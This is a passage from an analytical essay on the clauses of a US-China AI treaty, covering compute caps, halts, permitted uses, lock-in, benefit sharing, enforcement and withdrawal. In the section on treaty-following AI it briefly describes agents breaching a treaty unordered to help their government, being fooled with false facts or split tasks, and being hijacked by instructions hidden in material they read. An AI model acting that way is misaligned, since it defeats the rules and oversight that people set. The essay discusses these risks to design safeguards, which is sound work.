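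One possible clause would limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it. It counts the internal use of models for capabilities research as part of that research. In its illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and more computing power goes to customers. But a fixed share would restrain research less as a company's total computing power grew. If the total doubled every year, 20% of it would match the original 66% after about 21 months. A treaty would therefore need to limit the absolute amount, or set a share that shrinks as the total grows.

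The agreement would also need to define capabilities research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research if it makes AI any more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They want a narrower one so that companies can still use their remaining computing power for safety research and for serving the public, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than leave a loophole. Rival states that distrust each other will probably also need a definition that is too broad rather than too narrow, at least at first.

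A treaty could also require a delay between finishing a model and using it, including for the developer's own research. This would give the other state time to test the model and object. But the developer would accumulate powerful models that spies could steal, and that it could start using all at once if the treaty collapsed. A delay is therefore safer when combined with limits on training the next model.

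### How a halt would end

People who agree on a halt may disagree about when to end it. Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. MIRI's draft suggests stricter conditions, including a consensus that alignment methods work, a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the AI. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 asked for strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety.

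MIRI expects that such a halt might last for decades, and doubts that five years would be enough. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and his co-authors reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They may be right, but this is more a reason to be cautious about AI's answers than to expect decades of work. Even a model that can't solve the whole problem could help people run experiments and find flaws in safety cases.

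Nobody knows how long the work will take, so it matters what happens if the two sides can't agree that it is finished. Many limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expired on fixed dates. MIRI's halt would instead continue until the United States and China both agreed to lift it. With a fixed date, each state could prepare to race on the day the treaty ended. An open-ended halt removes that incentive but lets either state prolong the halt for its own advantage. A leading state that wanted to deploy would be inclined to say the conditions had been met, and a rival that feared it would be inclined to disagree. The halt could also end for reasons unrelated to safety. MIRI's draft acknowledges that governments might one day have to weigh abandoning the agreement against the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence first.

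Ending the halt all at once would be dangerous even if the conditions had been met honestly. If efficiency still tripled every year, five years of unused progress would let developers do about 240 times as much with the same compute. At the sixfold rate, they could do nearly 7,800 times as much. States could reduce this danger by raising the cap in small steps and testing the resulting models before each new step. They would have to agree on those steps at the start, before they knew which of them would benefit most from a quick release.

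### Research the clauses need

The United States and China most urgently need tests that both would trust. Their evaluators could begin with a model whose weights anyone can download, so that neither side had to reveal a secret. Each team would test it for dangerous abilities without seeing the other's results, and then they would compare conclusions. If they disagreed about a public model, they would have little hope of agreeing about a secret one, but they could find out why they disagreed. The teams could also take turns hiding an ability in a model for the other to find, which would show how often a developer could cheat without being caught.

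A compute cap would last about four years if efficiency grows threefold a year, but only about two and a half if it grows sixfold, so setting one requires better estimates of that growth. Researchers could measure it by regularly retraining a model to a fixed standard with the best methods available and recording the compute used. Setting a loss limit requires knowing how much reinforcement learning can improve a model after pretraining stops. Researchers could test this by starting from the same pretrained model and steadily increasing the amount of reinforcement learning to see whether the gains level off. If they don't, a limit on pretraining would delay advanced AI only briefly.

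Safety cases and monitoring milestones need to be tested on systems that are not yet dangerous. A developer could submit a safety case for an ordinary model to reviewers from a rival country and record which objections it could answer without revealing its methods. Researchers could set a monitoring milestone for one generation of models, then check whether monitors that reached it still worked on the next generation. If they usually failed, states would have a strong reason not to lift a halt on the basis of that milestone.

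## Clauses on permitted uses and shared benefits

An AI system that met every safety condition would still serve whatever purpose its developer gave it, and a rival state may fear that purpose as much as an accident. Belfield therefore proposed a second clause, covering how a state may use advanced AI and what goals it may give the system. He thought researchers had paid far less attention to this clause than to the one on alignment.

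A treaty would have to treat uses and goals differently. A use is a task, such as designing a drug, and inspectors could in principle find evidence of it in a data centre's records. A goal is what the system tries to bring about across all its tasks. Developers instil goals through training, but nobody can yet identify them by examining the finished system. So a state could keep to a list of permitted tasks while training a system that quietly favoured its own government in all of them.

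### The Short Reflection

Belfield called the negotiation over uses and goals the Short Reflection. The name plays on the Long Reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed. They want humanity to first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then take as long as it needs, perhaps generations, to work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

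Belfield argued that some of the work on hard moral questions has to happen before AGI is deployed, although people who discuss AGI often assume that all of it will be left to the Long Reflection. Whoever deploys the system must give it instructions on the first day, and those instructions may determine who can take part in any later discussion. A state that expects to lose its independence before that discussion gains little from a promise that it will be consulted.

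Negotiators have good reason to keep the agenda small. Frightened governments are poorly placed to settle moral questions in two years of talks, and diplomats speak for their rulers more than for the public or future generations. Negotiators don't need to agree on what a good future is, or even on why a use is acceptable. One government might want AI for medicine because it relieves suffering, and another because healthy workers produce more.

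States need to agree in advance on anything that nobody could undo later. For example, regulators can't recall an inherited genetic change once it has spread through a population, as they could a harmful drug. States may also need to limit what they do while a question remains open. They could postpone deciding whether digital minds deserve rights, but only if they agreed not to create millions of such minds before deciding.

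### Which uses states might accept

Belfield sorted possible uses by how widely states would accept them:

| Use | Belfield's judgement | Why a state might object |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Broadly acceptable | Methods for finding drugs can also find poisons |
| Better solar power, or fusion | Broadly acceptable | Oil exporters would lose income |
| New animated films | Broadly acceptable | Films can carry propaganda |
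| Spreading Nazism or worship of North Korea's rulers | Broadly unacceptable | Almost everyone rejects these ideologies |
| Fundamental physics | Disputed | It could lead to new weapons as well as new energy sources |
| Human enhancement, or uploading minds to computers | Disputed | Societies disagree about what people should become |
| Preventing global catastrophes | Disputed | It could involve surveillance and interference abroad |

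Belfield did not raise the first three objections, and they are weaker than the others. But they suggest that a treaty would have to approve particular kinds of work within a field such as medicine, rather than the whole field, and perhaps keep some of the results secret.

Preventing catastrophes is the most awkward case, because many safety researchers consider it the best reason to build advanced AI. A system told to prevent nuclear war might begin by disabling a state's missiles. Preventing an engineered pandemic might mean monitoring every biology laboratory in the world. Even asteroid deflection is dual-use, since a state that can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it.

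A ban on promoting ideologies is easy to agree on only while the examples are extreme, because governments tend to regard their own values as common sense. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy language models free of what he called "woke" bias. Each government could call the other's rule ideological and its own a safeguard.

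Much also depends on whether the treaty lists permitted uses or prohibited ones. Suppose two states each object to one proposed use in ten, and their objections are unrelated. If both must consent to every item on the list, a list of permitted uses would exclude 19% of the proposals, while a list of prohibited uses would exclude only 1%. Real objections would overlap more, which would narrow the gap, but a list of permitted uses would still be much stricter. That suits the first systems, when a mistake could be irreversible. However, it also lets either state block a harmless use to win a concession on something else.

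### How two states could read one clause

A clause meant to protect sovereignty while leaving room for emergencies might read:

> No party shall use advanced AI to interfere in another party's internal affairs, except where necessary to prevent an imminent global catastrophe.

Suppose state A is a democracy with a free press and state B is a one-party state. A's AI translates foreign news into B's language and helps readers get past B's censors. A considers this free expression, while B considers it interference. B exports a cheap AI assistant that avoids any criticism of B's government. B calls this an ordinary commercial product, but A sees it as an attempt to influence A's voters.

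The exception is more dangerous. If A believes that B is about to start a reckless training run, A could read "imminent global catastrophe" as permission to sabotage B's data centre, which B would see as an act of war. The clause would then give legal cover to the kind of attack the treaty was supposed to prevent.

The negotiators could replace these general terms with specific acts. They might forbid each party from using AI to enter the other's computer systems without permission, or to send messages to its population under a false identity. Investigators would at least know what to look for. But this would also outlaw spying with AI, which neither government would give up and both might need to check that the other was complying. A more realistic version would forbid only intrusions that alter or damage a system. B would still have to tolerate the translated news, and A would have to give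 up the right to act alone in an emergency, unless a joint body could confirm the danger quickly enough.

### The Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions

The United States and China have made a start on a clause about use, though neither has published a text. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the administration's term for AI in general. His remarks are in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

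The two leaders described the outcome more loosely. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least some minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It does not mention military decisions, and the only agreed result it lists is a plan of action for stable relations.

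Xi was repeating what he had urged in Washington two months earlier while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The public evidence for a specific promise about military decisions therefore comes mainly from Bessent. His account may still be right, since leaders often agree on more than they announce, but China could later deny the promise without contradicting Xinhua's report.

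Bessent described the promise in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The difference matters because some missile defences must react within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot. A rule covering every decision would restrict these defences, while a rule covering only major actions might not. But the narrower rule could also miss a long series of small attacks that together amounted to a major one.

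The word "involved" is just as open to interpretation. An officer could approve each target, watch the system and intervene if something looked wrong, or write its orders a week before it fired. All of these involve a human, but only the first requires the officer to consider every strike. An officer who had to approve 120 targets an hour would have 30 seconds for each, and might approve them with little thought.

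Earlier texts used different wording. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* describes a 2023 American declaration that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves a commander to decide how much is appropriate. Fortune (2024) reported that a non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul called for "human control and involvement", but only for the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign the document.

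The closest precedent is also about nuclear weapons. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans would make any decision to use them, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Even that narrow promise took a year of difficult diplomacy, as CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recounts. A year after the Lima meeting, an article in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged the two governments to work out how to implement and verify the promise.

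A promise about other weapons is harder to make. The Center for AI Policy points out that automation can bring a decisive battlefield advantage without consequences on the scale of a nuclear war, so armed forces have more reason to want it. The record of the United States and China supports this. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes a non-binding text, produced at a summit in Spain in February 2026, that affirmed human oversight of military AI and called for testing and transparency. Both countries declined to join. An analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributed China's refusal partly to the vagueness of phrases such as "responsible use", and the Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer.

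It also leaves out the accidents that could most easily start a crisis. CNAS asks what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. Neither event is a major operation that somebody chose to launch. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents. That channel may do more to contain such accidents than a rule about who gives the orders.

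Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. To turn it into a clause, the governments would need to publish one text in both languages, list the actions it covers and specify what the human must know and be able to stop. The understanding requires little of them at present, because neither has to give up a weapon or slow its research. Their willingness to write the clause would therefore be an easy test of whether they could agree on more valuable uses.

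### Lock-in

A clause on goals could matter for far longer than a rule about weapons, because advanced AI might allow lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines this possibility. Past regimes lost their hold when founders died, successors reinterpreted their wishes, or soldiers or officials refused orders.

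AGI could remove these weaknesses. A regime could preserve an AI system that understood its founding values in detail and consult it whenever a dispute arose, even centuries later. Copies of the system could replace officials, police and soldiers, and would not age or change their views. Digital storage also makes errors easy to correct. If each of three copies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting an item, and the regime keeps the version that most copies share, the chance of preserving the wrong version is about three in a million.

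Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument depends on developers learning to give AI stable goals, and it shows only that such an institution is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

A uses clause could make lock-in less likely by forbidding states to give AI goals that later generations can't revise, or to build automated police and armies that answer to one person. But the governments that write the clause also have an interest in staying in power. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists a ban on AI agents that support coups against democratically elected or "simply incumbent" governments as an example of possible common ground. Washington and Beijing might both sign that. Unless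 the treaty also restricted what governments may do to their own citizens with AI, it would protect dictatorships and leave their opponents unprotected.

A treaty among all the great powers would also bring the world closer to the condition Finnveden and his co-authors describe, in which one institution has most of the world's power behind it. Rivalry between states is dangerous, but it has also brought down regimes that their own people couldn't remove.

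Negotiators could reduce this risk by having the clauses on goals expire unless the parties renew them. But expiry would make the treaty less reassuring to a weaker state, which wants promises that last. One compromise would be to make the limits on seizing power long-lasting and keep everything else open to revision. The parties would also have to forbid using AI to obstruct a revision, for example by intimidating the people who proposed it.

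### Sharing the benefits

A lagging state that signs a treaty gives up its chance of overtaking the leader or stopping it by force, so it will want something in return. It may also fear that AI will ruin its export industries even if the leader never threatens it, and that a growing gap in wealth will become a gap in military power. A share of the benefits addresses all of these concerns, provided the leader delivers it.

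*Treaty-Following AI* describes deals in which leading states promise allies, neutral states or even rivals a proportional or progressive share of AI's future benefits. Suppose the leader's gains could be either 100 or 1,000. A proportional share of 10% would pay 10 or 100. A progressive scheme might take 5% of the first 100 and 30% of anything above it, which would pay 5 or 275. Under the progressive scheme, the leader gives up little if the gains are small, and the laggard gets the most help if the gap becomes enormous. But an enormous gap would also make it easiest for the leader to stop paying.

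The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies a similar idea to companies. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of any profits extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. A company's promise has the advantage that courts could enforce it, but only if the government controlling those courts wanted it enforced. A state negotiating with a rival would therefore want that government to make the promise too.

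The form of the benefit matters as much as its size. Payments or access to the leader's AI leave the laggard dependent, because the leader can cut them off at any time. If the leader hands over a copy of the model, it can't take the copy back, but the laggard could remove the safeguards or use the model to design weapons. Joint ownership of a laboratory, which Goldstein and Salib favour, falls between the two. Each partner would have its own staff in the laboratory, although the country hosting the computers could still seize them.

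Delivering part of the benefit in advance would reduce how much the other state has to rely on the rest of the promise. In the example of states A and B, B can get 25 by acting before deployment, so it has to be 75% confident that A will deliver the promised 30. If A handed over 10 of the 30 before deployment, in a form it couldn't take back, a broken promise would leave B with 20 instead of 10, and B would need only 50% confidence. If A handed over 15, B would lose nothing by waiting even if A broke the rest of the promise.

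But 15 out of 100 is a lot to hand over within two years. The payment would have to be something of lasting value, such as factories, patents or energy infrastructure. Advanced chips would lose value faster, and they would also help B build the kind of system the treaty was meant to delay.

### Treaty-following AI

If states can't trust one another's promises about how they will use AI and share its benefits, they might build those promises into the AI itself. Treaty-following AI agents would generally obey the government using them but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The idea extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI", which would refuse to break domestic law.

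The article's case for it begins with the harm ordinary agents could do to treaties. An agent loyal to a government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being told to, because doing so seemed to help that government. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Such an agent is also less likely than a human official to object, leak the story or fear punishment. In experiments the article cites, people who wanted a task done dishonestly got far more cooperation from machines than from other people.

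A treaty-following agent would check each instruction and each step of its own plan against the treaty. If the treaty protected power grids, the agent would refuse an official's order to disable another country's grid but would still help defend its own country's. The treaty could also require an agent to act, for example by releasing payments to a lagging state. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that these agents might make it nearly impossible for states to revoke promises to share benefits, and that states could accept less intrusive inspections because the agents would enforce the treaty themselves.

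The agent has to interpret the text before anyone else does. It could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, but lawyers who follow those rules often disagree. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, its official versions in different languages carry equal authority, so an agent might reach one conclusion from the English text and another from the Chinese. States could instead write special rules of interpretation and have an arbitral body settle disputes. That would give more consistent answers, but a military agent can't wait weeks for a ruling, so it would need a default for doubtful cases. An enemy could paralyse an agent that refused whenever it was unsure, while a government whose agent acted when unsure could benefit from every ambiguity.

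The agent could also understand the treaty but be wrong about the facts. An official might tell it that the power grid it was attacking was a simulation, or divide the attack into harmless-looking tasks for different agents. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. And a government could use another system. The article concentrates on agents that states deploy, but a state could evade its treaty by handing the work to a private company whose agents had no such restriction.

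Even rare mistakes would become a diplomatic problem at scale. If a government ran a million agents, each taking 100 relevant actions a day, and they misapplied the treaty once in a million actions, they would cause 100 breaches a day. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states should be legally responsible for what their agents do, which would at least prevent a government from blaming its software. The other parties would then need a way to tell whether a breach was an error or government policy.

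All this assumes that developers can train an agent to put a treaty above its government's orders, which is part of the unsolved alignment problem. Scale AI has marketed its military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the law of war, but a model that has learned a rule may still break it. Treaty-following agents are therefore more promising as a second safeguard, in areas where a few failures would be tolerable, than as a reason to let a rival deploy a superintelligence. They would also make lock-in more likely if nobody could change the text they obeyed, and a government that could change it alone could more easily exploit lock-in.

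### Research these clauses need

Very little evidence exists on which uses governments would accept. Researchers could give former officials from the United States, China and other countries the same list of specific uses and ask them to approve, reject or conditionally approve each one. They should also ask each group to predict the others' answers. If each side would accept a use but expects the other to refuse, negotiators could settle it early. For each use, the list should state who would run the system and who would see the results, because an official might approve cancer research at an international laboratory but reject it at a rival's military institute.

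Draft clauses need a similar trial. Two teams of lawyers could independently apply the same draft, in English and Chinese, to a set of incidents such as a mistaken cyberattack or an uncensored news service. The drafters could then replace the words that led the teams to disagree. Researchers could run treaty-following agents from several countries on the same incidents, then give them false facts and tasks split into parts to see how often they still refused to violate the treaty. The researchers could begin with a published treaty whose meaning courts have already discussed, to have an independent standard for judging the answers.

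The most useful thing to learn about shared benefits would be how much a lagging state would have to receive to stop preferring to race. Interviews and negotiation exercises could compare offers of money, access to AI and joint ownership, and vary how much of each the lagging state received before the leader deployed. Negotiators would then know whether a leader could provide enough in advance to change a rival's decision.

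## Clauses on membership, decisions, enforcement and withdrawal

Rules about training, uses and benefits help only if they bind enough countries and somebody can apply them when the parties disagree. A treaty therefore also has to specify who joins, who makes decisions, what happens to violators and how a party can leave.

### Two states, a coalition or everyone

The United States and China could reach an agreement fastest without other states, and might not need to bargain over its content. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier understanding in which each government had its own reasons for limiting the role of AI, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. This works when states give up little by holding back, but it can't solve the commitment problem, because a state that expects to gain by deploying has no such reason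 for restraint.

A pact between two states also leaves other countries free to continue. If the United States stopped alone, China would soon make up its six-month lag. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral pact therefore gives the two countries time to bring in others.

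Countries that stay out of a pact could undermine it without building superintelligence themselves. In an essay on such countries, MIRI warns that a party could secretly move its research to one of them, or that a few leading researchers could emigrate there. Companies in those countries would avoid the treaty's costs and could undercut their competitors, who would then press their own governments not to join.

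A coalition could close many of these gaps because so few companies make advanced AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the countries that host these companies joined the United States and China, outsiders would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out. Taiwan's disputed status makes its membership awkward, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty but accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

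*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that smaller powers could set conditions on access to their markets, which might influence AI companies even before the great powers agreed on anything.

A universal treaty would have the strongest claim to legitimacy, since every country would share the risk and have a say, but it would also take the longest to negotiate. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the Trump administration as aggressively dismissive of global AI governance and argues that the hardest problems will need both great powers to be directly involved. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* predicts that the rest of the world will follow if those two lead. Countries with AI ambitions of their own may not, but starting with the United States and China is sensible. The chipmaking countries would need to join soon afterwards, before outsiders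 could stockpile chips.

### A joint project or monitored national ones

The parties could run a joint AI project instead of inspecting each other's. Supporters often point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is a closer analogy because its members include rivals. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States contribute mostly components instead of cash, and all have access to the resulting technology.

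These projects show that rivals can build expensive machines together, but no member could use a particle collider to overpower the others. The openness that suits physics would also be dangerous in AI, because a partner could learn the methods, leave and use them alone. Joint projects can also be slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. The United States left an earlier phase of the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003.

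A joint project would still deal with the commitment problem more directly than national projects could. In the example of states A and B, B fears the period after A alone has deployed. If both obtain the system at the same time, there is no such period. The remaining danger is that the host seizes the project, which would raise its share from 70 to 90 if it were A. The partners could make seizure less useful by putting the computers in a third country and dividing the key that decrypts the model, so that neither could run it alone. Under monitored national projects, each state keeps its own chips, staff and models, and could therefore break out at any time.

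Monitored national projects are still more likely than a joint one. The national projects already exist, though the monitoring does not, while a joint project would require governments to merge competing companies and share their most valuable secrets with a rival. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly was the most feasible approach, but identified policies that would help with all three. The approaches could also be used in sequence, as in MIRI's draft, which starts with monitored national programmes and may end with a single global project. A small joint laboratory that tested existing models would let the two countries practise working together before either had much that the other could steal.

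### Who decides

An earlier version of the MIRI draft was a universal treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency that resembles a UN body. The later version by Scher and his co-authors gives most of the power to the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work:

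| | Universal version | Version led by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets overall policy | A conference of all parties, with one vote each | The Executive Council |
| Who sits on the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with the option of adding others |
| How the council orders an inspection of a suspected site | By majority | By consensus |
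| Who sees the details of a declared training run | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body and both governments |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale like the UN's | Council members |

Under the universal version, eight of the 15 council members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese laboratory even if both countries objected. Neither country is likely to accept that. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect these two countries' lead in AI, and that fewer members can react more quickly.

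But consensus gives China and the United States too much protection, making the two countries most able to build superintelligence the hardest to hold to account. Each could block an inspection on its own territory. Because the council needs consensus for all its active decisions, each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by keeping their intelligence services involved and requiring the technical body to pass on everything it learns. Each government might therefore discover that the other had cheated, but the council couldn't officially confirm it.

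A better rule would deny a state any vote on inspections of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, and lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. With a council of two, each state could then order inspections of the other. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent harassment.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would let national AI safety institutes decide whether to pause. Technical staff might agree on the facts more easily than diplomats would. But the institutes answer to their governments, and the existing network of institutes does not include China.

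Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) put more weight on each country's own interest in restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The independence of the audits is an important difference from MIRI's later draft, in which American and Chinese inspectors check each other's training runs and a council of the two governments settles disputes.

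If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, an agreement mainly needs to reassure each side that the other is also holding back, and a trusted auditor could provide much of that reassurance. MIRI's draft is also designed for a state that wants to break out anyway. If a government was confident that it could win a race safely, an audit could expose its efforts but couldn't stop them.

### Rewards and sanctions

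To make membership worthwhile, MIRI would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical support and the cost of monitoring. The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders and could ban imports of their AI services. A country that buys all its chips abroad and has no plans for a frontier model would give up little by joining, and would lose access to the coalition's chips if it stayed out. A country that hopes to build its own frontier models would need a better offer, perhaps including a seat on the council. However, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the council might only ever include the United States and China.

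The draft also requires a member to acknowledge a complaint against it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. This timetable is fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but too slow to stop somebody from copying a finished model.

Sanctions are more credible against a small country than against either leader. China can retaliate because it controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out. Tariffs on Chinese goods also became less effective as supply chains shifted to avoid them.

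In many treaties, a state can respond to a violation by suspending its own matching obligation. In an AI agreement, that would mean responding to a prohibited training run with a similar run, which would punish the violator by making the world more dangerous. Deposits that a violator loses automatically would be safer, and neither side would have to persuade the other to impose the penalty.

### Article XII

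The most controversial part of MIRI's draft is Article XII, which authorises "Protective Actions" to prevent superintelligence. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build it, a party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. These actions may be taken against members and non-members, including states that have left the agreement.

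The legal objection is that the UN Charter generally prohibits force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack and might be months away from harming anyone. MIRI's draft asserts that the scale and speed of the danger may justify acting earlier. A treaty can't settle the matter by itself, because Charter obligations override those in other treaties. It also can't take away the rights of countries that never joined it.

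Koplow (2016) describes a similar difficulty with a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would need a military option as a last resort, but using it would ordinarily require a Security Council decision. The United States and China can each veto those decisions, so the Security Council would never authorise force against either.

Article XII also leaves a great deal to the attacker's judgement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits aims at superintelligence. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would meet that test, although DeepSeek-V3 used more compute and didn't endanger humanity. The attacker would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but only afterwards, when the Executive Council reviewed the action. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* quotes the view that a state must decide for itself whether to act in self-defence,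 but an impartial body should make the final judgement on whether it acted legally. The Executive Council has only two members, so it could hardly be impartial if one had attacked the other.

The other main objection is that force could escalate. Under the draft, parties promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. A nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked would have little reason to keep that promise, and would probably dispute that the attack was measured. It would also have to decide quickly whether the attack was the start of a wider war.

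A government could also use Article XII as a pretext. In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in what Washington presented as law enforcement. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that China, Russia and India are watching such precedents. MIRI's draft prohibits using a Protective Action to change a regime or take territory, but the attacker would be the first to interpret that rule.

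Scher and colleagues answer that states would act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty said. Similar agreements often leave this implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to spell it out, partly because a threat to act deters better when everyone understands it, and partly because a written rule can set limits. Under Article XII, a state must normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must then publish its reasons, name its targets, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed.

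The draft cites the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures work. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would react.

The defence of Article XII is reasonable when the target is a small country that is building a dangerous system and has ignored every warning. Written limits are better than an unwritten threat, and other states might tolerate an attack that kept to them. Attacking a nuclear power would remain extremely dangerous, and Article XII would mostly add a legal argument for doing it. Negotiators could narrow the article by requiring an independent technical panel to confirm the facts, within a few days, before anyone used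 force. Between nuclear powers, they could limit it to methods that both sides had accepted in advance, such as switching off chips remotely.

### Leaving the agreement

A party may leave MIRI's agreement on 12 months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. This wording is common in treaties. The agreement is unusual in requiring the leaving state, during the notice period, to hand its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to controllers approved by the council or permanently disable them.

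Notice alone isn't enough. Suppose a state could build a dangerous system in six months with the chips it has, and the treaty requires three months' notice. If the state obeys the rules until it leaves, the others have nine months before the system is ready, but can inspect only during the first three. If it starts secretly on the day it gives notice, they have six months, and the system is half finished when inspections end. Sanctions would probably take longer than that to change the government's mind. The other states could restart their own programmes, but that would resume the race.

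Extending the notice period to 12 months helps if the state obeys the rules during that time. A state that cheats from the first day could finish in month six, while it was still officially a member. What matters more is how quickly it loses its chips. If it gives them up at a steady rate over 12 months, it has half of them on average, so it could do as much work as the full set would do in six months. That is exactly enough to finish the system:

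| How the state gives up its chips | Work it could do first, in months at full strength | Share of a six-month project |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end of 12 months | 12 | 200% |
| Steadily over 12 months | 6 | 100% |
| Half at once, the rest steadily over 12 months | 3 | 50% |
| Steadily over 6 months | 3 | 50% |
| Steadily over 3 months | 1.5 | 25% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the state evades or expels the inspectors and that half the chips do half the work. MIRI's draft sets a 12-month deadline but no schedule within it, so a state could keep all its chips until the last day. The treaty should require the state to surrender most of its chips early, and the schedule should get shorter as better methods reduce the time a dangerous project needs.

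Penalties can then enforce each step. The state might have a week to declare all its chips, a month to surrender half and three months to surrender the rest. If it missed the first deadline, it would lose its deposit and its access to new chips. Missing the second would bring trade sanctions. Force would become a possibility only if the state expelled the inspectors or started a prohibited run. The early penalties have to take effect while most of the work remains. They also have to leave the state with something more to lose, or it might as well carry on. A state that changed its mind should get its chips back.

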